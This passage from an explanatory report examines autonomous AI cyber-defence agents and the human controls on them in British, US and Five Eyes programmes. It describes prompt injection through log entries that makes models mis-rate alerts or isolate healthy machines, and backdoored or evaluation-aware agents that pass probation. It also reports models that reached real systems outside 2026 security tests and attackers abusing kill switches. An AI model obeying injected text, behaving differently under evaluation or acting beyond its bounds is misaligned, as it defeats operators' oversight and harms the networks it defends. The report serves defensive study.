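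With Claude Opus 4.5, these measures reduced wrong severity ratings under attack from 53.1% to 12.5%. The 53.1% includes alerts that the model would have rated wrongly without the attack. Counting only those it rated correctly before the attacker's text appeared, the failure rate fell from 21.9% to 4.7%. The researchers wrote the rules by hand for the kinds of incident they tested, so the improvement may be smaller for other kinds. When the task was to collect clues, the best existing filter did better than StateFence with three of the four models. General filters can delete evidence, but these results do not show that all of them do so often.

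A defender can also limit what a successful injection achieves. StateFence blocks risky actions unless the model cites at least two separate pieces of evidence. An attacker who can write one log entry can usually write two, so it would be safer to require at least one piece of evidence from a sensor the attacker cannot influence. Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring a model to cite the exact fields behind any verdict of "harmless" and treating its output on serious alerts only as advice.

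Injection can also make an agent overreact, for example by leading it to classify healthy machines as infected. This may not be difficult, since the models in OpenSec already isolated machines on weak evidence. A fixed cap on isolations would still limit the damage.

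## What are armed forces and governments building, and under what human control?

Governments have tested autonomous cyber-defence agents on realistic military equipment, but the agents closest to daily use still leave risky decisions to people. Britain finished a four-year research programme in March 2025 and is now planning a national system. The US Army picked two companies for a small pilot in October 2026. None of these projects has publicly shown, outside simulators, that its agents can withstand an attacker who studies them.

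### Britain's four-year experiment

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, funded the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD), which produced much of the British work described earlier, including the PrimAITE simulator, BAE Systems' double-oracle defenders and the Co-Decyber truck convoy. In *Automatic Jack* (2021), a contract document for one of the programme's tools, Dstl said that military networks were becoming more complex and more closely tied to allied and civilian systems, while attacks were growing more sophisticated. It wanted agents that could respond to an intruder "without human intervention".

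According to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter*, written shortly before the programme ended, the long-term hope was "Full Auto" cyber defence for military platforms. The nearer goals were to build a concept demonstrator, improve British suppliers' skills and find out where machine learning does and doesn't work. Frazer-Nash, which led the research on defensive concepts, gave out more than 100 contracts and over £20 million.

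In the most notable trial, the engineering company BMT and the data-science firm ADSP worked with Dstl to put a team of learned agents onto a realistic stand-in for the Royal Navy's platform management system, which controls a ship's machinery. Frazer-Nash believes this was a world first for automated defence of a military industrial control system. The trial was an advance on simulation because the agents had to read the equipment's own data and send commands that it accepted. Connecting them successfully does not show how well they would protect a ship at sea.

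Frazer-Nash and another company, Exalens, also put a "cyber first aid" agent on one of Dstl's drone systems. They reported successful integration in the first field trials and planned more tests.

The tools closest to military use were less ambitious. Military units tried or planned to try software that helps human defenders understand a network and an attacker, and the Defence Cyber Range, a training facility, was interested in programs that imitate ordinary users and intruders. After four years, ARCD had working demonstrations of autonomous response, but its most immediate benefit was to people who would still make the decisions.

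### Measuring the mission

QinetiQ, a defence company, ran ARCD's testing separately from the teams that built the agents. It designed a six-phase test and evaluation process, which evaluators repeat as they find and reduce risks. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* describes applying this process to agents that ADSP, BMT and Frazer-Nash had trained to defend a simulated military communication network. QinetiQ tested the agents in PrimAITE, then moved the best one to PalisAIDE, a more realistic environment.

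The evaluators judged the agents by how far the network's users could achieve four mission objectives. They compared normal operation, operation under attack, and recovery with the agents' help. They also ran the agents without an attack to see whether the agents themselves harmed the mission.

That last comparison matters because most missions will probably not involve a cyberattack, and testing the agent only under attack would miss any harm it does the rest of the time. Suppose 95% of a unit's messages arrive on time with no attack and no agent. An attack cuts this to 60%, and the agent brings it back to 85%. When there is no attack, the agent's mistakes lower it from 95% to 90%. The agent gains 25 percentage points in missions with an attack and loses 5 in the others, so it is worth having only if attacks occur in more than one mission in six.

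QinetiQ found differences between the two environments that affected the agent, and concluded that more varied training could make it more robust. It also listed the work that remained after the programme ended. Armed forces still need standards for accepting an agent into service, better ways for agents and human operators to work together, and tools for connecting agents to operational systems.

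### DARPA's training grounds

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, ran a similar programme, Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments (CASTLE). DARPA (2022) announced plans for a toolkit that would set up realistic networks and use reinforcement learning to train agents against skilled, persistent intruders. The agency also promised in *Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments* to release datasets so that others could measure defences in the same way.

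*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, a paper from the British programme, gives CASTLE's dates as 2022–2025. *DARPA CASTLE*, a web page by one of its researchers, describes a four-year, $6.89 million grant led by Vanderbilt University and involving the United States, Britain and Canada. Dstl and DARPA agreed to collaborate, and BAE Systems worked with CASTLE teams to test its agents against unfamiliar attackers and network layouts.

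One result is a working copy of the CAGE 2 network, which lets researchers compare how an agent behaves in the CybORG simulator and on an emulated network. A project that used this copy combined learned components with behaviour trees, which are branching sets of rules that a person can read. In a status report on SoS-VO, a website for security researchers, the team reports that its agents are robust to adaptive attacks. That result would be important if the attackers had trained against the finished defender, as Trident did. The test would be much easier if the attackers only switched between prepared tactics.

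### Project Griffin

The US Army's programme began with a war game in April 2026. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the Army invited companies including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and CrowdStrike to work through an imaginary Indo-Pacific crisis with continuous cyberattacks. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, later described the scenario as thousands of autonomous attacks at once. Army officials identified about 20 capabilities that might help and narrowed them to three projects, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. One of these, Project Griffin, is intended to automate the response to attacks.

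In August, the Army asked companies for proposals for the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON). The system would take in data from the Army's network sensors, decide whether an attack was under way, and send commands to security software the Army already uses, such as Microsoft Defender. The commands fall into seven types, from temporary firewall blocks to fixes for software flaws.

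DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* describes the controls that the Army asked for:

- Administrators can set and adjust "confidence thresholds", which determine how strong a response the agent may make.
- A "master kill switch" stops pending autonomous actions at the higher response levels within seconds.
- An "undo" function reverses commands that the agents have already sent.
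- An automatic audit trail records every action.

The Army needs both the kill switch and the undo function. A software update takes long enough that an operator might stop it with the kill switch, but a firewall block may take effect before anyone reaches the switch, so the operator can only undo it.

The confidence thresholds work like the C/(C + L) rule, so they are reliable only if the agent's estimates are accurate. No sensible threshold would have stopped the agent in the earlier example, which calculated a 99.8% probability of an intrusion after three alerts about one software update.

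More than 100 companies applied. In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total, according to *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026). So far IRON consists of a set of requirements and two contracts, with no public test results. Pugh expects the agents to respond together with a human operator and "perhaps in the future even autonomously", and he acknowledges that this raises unsettled policy and legal questions.

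### Agents already on the Army's network

Army Cyber Command already uses other agents. In April 2026 it set up a small team, Task Force Lexington, to train agents for particular jobs, such as analysing a suspicious machine. By August, 17 units that included AI agents were searching the US military's network every day. Their commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, told a conference, "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf," according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*.

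Soldiers use AI in much the same way elsewhere in the command. In the U.S. Army's *Speed as a weapon*, a member of the command says that the software finds a threat and the soldier decides how to intercept it.

Eubank plans to loosen the restrictions gradually, treating each agent like a new human operator who earns more freedom with experience. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), the agents first practise in a sandbox, an isolated test network. People check their work and retrain them before letting them onto the Army's part of the real network.

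Giving an agent more freedom as it builds a good record is a sensible way to catch ordinary mistakes. If an agent completes 1,000 typical tasks without a serious error, its true error rate on such tasks is probably below 0.3%. But this estimate doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker's inputs are not typical. An agent with a perfect record may still obey an instruction hidden in a log, and a backdoored policy would perform well throughout its probation. A good record should earn an agent more freedom only if the record includes deliberate attempts to mislead the agent.

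### A shield for a whole country

Cyber Shield is Britain's plan to use AI agents to protect government networks and critical services such as energy and water. It is a joint project of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and the government's science and technology department. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses, and "blue" agents would defend against attacks in real time. According to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*, the agents would at first only identify weaknesses and threats, and later fix them automatically.

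The NCSC published a list of six necessary functions in July 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes them as follows:

1. reliable, explainable AI that organisations can use on working systems
2. "federated" agents, which communicate securely with each other while each organisation controls its own
3. agents that find and fix weaknesses on a scale people could not manage
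4. agents that use information from other organisations to detect and contain intruders
5. automatic scanning of important British internet addresses
6. rapid national responses, such as blocking a malicious website everywhere

The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that some automatic scanning already exists but fully autonomous repair does not. ARCD offers a small example of how hard repair can be. In a six-month project, one contractor scanned deliberately weakened virtual machines remotely but ran out of time to complete the repairs. The scanner also missed several flaws the researchers had planted. Language models have since become much better at finding flaws, but a repair still has to leave the system working.

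Federation would let a hospital keep control of its own agent while benefiting from a warning from a power company's agent. It would also spread mistakes. If an attacker tricks one agent into reporting that a payment service is malicious, hundreds of organisations might block it within a minute. Each organisation could reduce the danger by treating a shared warning as evidence to check against its own records. Checking takes time, so national blocks would probably need a short trial in a few places first, even during an emergency.

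In May, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said the new capability should be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The NCSC gave no timetable in July. *Cyber Shield* (2026), a page in the NCSC's October annual review, describes the programme's aim as building "agentic detection, analysis and response".

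### In, on and out of the loop

Military planners describe human control by a person's place in the "loop" of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the agent proposes an action and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in while the agent works.

The table applies these arrangements to the earlier timing example, in which an automatic block takes effect 21 seconds after an intruder first gains access. The fastest intruder in CrowdStrike's data moved to a second machine after 27 seconds, and the average criminal intruder did so after 29 minutes.

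| Arrangement | When the block takes effect | Against the 27-second intruder | Against the 29-minute intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop, with approval after 10 minutes | About 10 minutes | Too late | In time |
| On the loop, with 10 seconds to veto the block | 31 seconds | Too late | In time |
| On the loop, with the power to undo the block | 21 seconds | In time | In time |
| Out of the loop | 21 seconds | In time | In time |

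An agent with no human supervisor responds no faster than one whose actions a person can undo afterwards, so the reasons to remove the supervisor are a shortage of staff or an unreliable link. Approval in advance works well against the average intruder if someone is on duty. A company with a staffed security centre might therefore let its agent act without waiting for approval only when an attack is moving unusually fast.

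Human approval fails sooner when there are many attacks at once. Suppose an agent in a scenario like the Army's asks for approval of 3,000 actions, and each takes an analyst two minutes to review. Ten analysts would need ten hours. They might start approving every action without reading the requests, and their approval would then no longer control what the agent does.

A person on the loop may also react too slowly to a misled agent. If the agent isolates one machine every second, the operator takes 30 seconds to notice, and the kill switch takes another 5 to work, the agent will have isolated 35 machines. A fixed limit of 20 isolations would stop it at 20 even if the operator never noticed, so a kill switch is a poor substitute for a limit on the agent's actions. The switch must also work while the agent is busy, and in CAGE 4 many of the simulated supervisor's orders failed for that reason.

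### What an agent may do without asking

A pre-authorised action list lets people make some of these decisions before an attack, when they have time to think. It sets out what the agent may do alone, under which conditions and up to what limit. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC recommends judging an automated action by five factors: its reach, its impact, how critical the affected system is, how predictable the result is, and whether the action is reversible. An invented list based on these factors might look like this.

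| Action | The agent's authority | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Block a laptop's new connections for one minute | May act alone, on up to 20 laptops at a time | The block expires by itself |
| Isolate a laptop | May act alone if the chance of compromise is above 10% | Reconnect it |
| Isolate the payroll server | Must ask the duty officer | Reconnect it and process any missed payments |
| Restore the payroll server | Must ask, and must first save a copy of the disk | Put the copy back, which may bring back the intruder |
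| Disconnect the computer that controls a vehicle's brakes | Never | Nobody can reverse a crash |

Reversing a command does not always reverse its effects. An operator can reconnect the payroll server in a second, but that does not help staff who have already missed a rent payment. Undoing a correct action also helps the attacker, since reconnecting a compromised laptop restores the intruder's access. An attacker who gains access to IRON's undo function or kill switch could use either to switch off the defence, so both need at least as much protection as the agents themselves. The agent should also not be able to change its own list.

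*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six national agencies led by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), similarly advises that a system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when human approval is needed. It also recommends preventing the agent from altering its logs, because a hijacked agent could otherwise leave an audit trail that looks normal.

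### When the link fails

A ship may lose its satellite link while its agent is waiting for permission to isolate a navigation computer. The owners can set the agent beforehand to take more authority whenever it is cut off, to take less, or to keep the same.

If an agent gains authority when it loses contact with its human operators, an attacker can jam the link and then provoke the agent into isolating healthy machines. If it loses authority, jamming switches off part of the defence. Keeping the same list of actions it may take without approval removes both reasons to jam the link, but actions that need approval are then unavailable until the link returns.

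A crew member could approve some of those actions on the spot, even without much knowledge of cyber security. A ship's captain may not be able to tell whether the navigation computer is infected, but knows better than a distant analyst whether the ship can manage without it for ten minutes. An uncrewed drone has nobody aboard to ask, so its owners may have to authorise a few stronger responses in advance, such as restarting a radio, and accept that the agent will sometimes make the wrong choice.

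When the link returns, the agent needs to send the operations centre a short record of what it did, which actions are still running and which machines it suspects before the centre resumes sending orders. The centre should also check that the messages come from the agent, since an intruder may have taken over the ship's computers while the link was down.

### The argument about speed

The case for more autonomy rests on the belief that human defenders will soon be too slow and too few. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's purchases of defensive cyber tools, told companies that the Army responds to threats "at the human speed" and needs to respond at machine speed. Frazer-Nash predicts in *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) that human defenders will soon be unable to keep up with AI-powered attacks. The NCSC expects attacks that carry out every stage of an intrusion autonomously.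 These forecasts come from organisations that build or buy such systems. Martin reported in September 2026 that cyberattacks had not yet risen on the scale of the recent surge in software fixes.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI in the way attackers can. An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, but a defender may never know whether an action stopped an attack or whether there was an attack to stop. A failed attack also often does the attacker little harm, while a mistaken defensive action can take down the defender's own business. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

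The point about success signals fits the simulator results. QinetiQ could measure an agent's benefit because it could run the same mission with and without an attack, and with and without the agent. Someone defending a real network can't make these comparisons, because events happen only once. If an agent isolates a server and no further trouble follows, it may have stopped an intruder or only disrupted legitimate work, so it would be unwise to let the agent learn from that outcome alone.

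This does not mean that a person must approve every action. Blocking one laptop for a minute risks very little, and people can assess that risk in advance and take responsibility for the rule that allows it. Chismon's argument is much stronger against automatic repairs to a critical server, where the result is harder to predict and a mistake would do more harm. He considers safe autonomous action an unsolved problem and suggests starting with tasks such as summarising threat reports.

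The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) are more cautious still in their joint guidance. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. They want a person to approve actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets. Under a strict reading, an agent could not restore an important machine on its own, and perhaps could not do several of the things the Army wants from IRON. The US National Security Agency helped write the advice, so the American government is urging caution while also buying autonomous systems.

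The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The guidance mainly concerns agents based on language models in all kinds of organisations, most of which do not face thousands of simultaneous attacks. It also supports giving agents more independence in stages, which is roughly Eubank's plan. The agencies' recommendation that an uncertain agent stop and ask a person is harder to apply to cyber defence, because the agent is nearly always uncertain during an intrusion and an attacker can make it more so. A defending agent should probably take a small, reversible action, such as the one-minute block, while it waits for an answer.

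Recent accidents explain some of the caution. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. Sok called one of the incidents a "reality check" and warned that vulnerable agents could make the Army's network easier to attack. Eubank says that none of Army Cyber Command's agents has acted outside its bounds, and credits the tight limits on what they may do. Loosening those limits will make that record a less useful guide to how the agents will behave.

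Security practitioners have more ordinary doubts about Cyber Shield. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio points out that many essential organisations still run old equipment and install fixes slowly, so their defence will not work at machine speed however capable the agents are. Michael Jepson, who leads a team that tests companies' defences, often finds weak passwords and poor monitoring, and says that organisations are usually breached through such basic failures rather than by sophisticated AI attacks. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asks who will deal with all the weaknesses the agents find.

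Jepson's objection is partly about priorities. An agent that isolates a machine is useful even when the intruder got in with a weak password, but fixing the password policy would be cheaper. The lack of monitoring is more serious, because an agent cannot respond to an intrusion that no sensor records. The NCSC accepts that the project faces "significant delivery challenges". It plans to test each function with a few government and critical organisations before expanding. Chismon tells everyone else to keep improving their security in the traditional way for now.

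### What the programmes ask about attackers

The programmes differ in how much evidence they ask for that an agent can withstand someone who studies it.

| Programme | What it asks for or plans | Public results |
|---|---|---|
| ARCD | Tests in varied scenarios and against unfamiliar attackers; an exercise with human attackers | Double-oracle results in simulators |
| CASTLE | Repeatable tests against skilled intruders | One team's report of robustness to adaptive attacks |
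| IRON | Agents that do not make the network easier to attack | None yet |
| Cyber Shield | Reliable agents that communicate securely | None yet |

ARCD went furthest. Besides BAE Systems' work, its researchers at the Alan Turing Institute studied how to remove backdoors from learned policies. The consultancy Accenture was due to run the programme's first exercise in which human experts attacked a trained agent. This could have been the programme's most informative test, since people may try attacks that no trained attacking agent has learned, but the results do not seem to be public.

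The Army has described IRON's controls in more detail than any test its agents must pass. An audit trail helps investigators after an attack and an undo function limits the damage, but neither makes an agent harder to fool. The Five Eyes guidance is more specific about testing and recommends attacking agents in a sandbox before deployment, testing them at different levels of autonomy, and repeating such exercises while they are in use. ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn that language-model agents may behave differently during evaluation, so a good sandbox result may overstate an agent's safety on a real network.

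*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army's Cyber Institute, describes the wider problem as a "control deficit", in which the technology is advancing faster than the means of making it robust, trusted and properly governed. Griffin is small enough for the Army to begin closing that gap before it buys more. The Army could give a red team the complete system, including its thresholds and limits, and several weeks to practise. The team could then try to hide an intrusion, provoke the agents into isolating healthy machines, and trigger the kill switch without permission. The Army could measure how much of the network still worked after each attack and how long the operators took to regain control.
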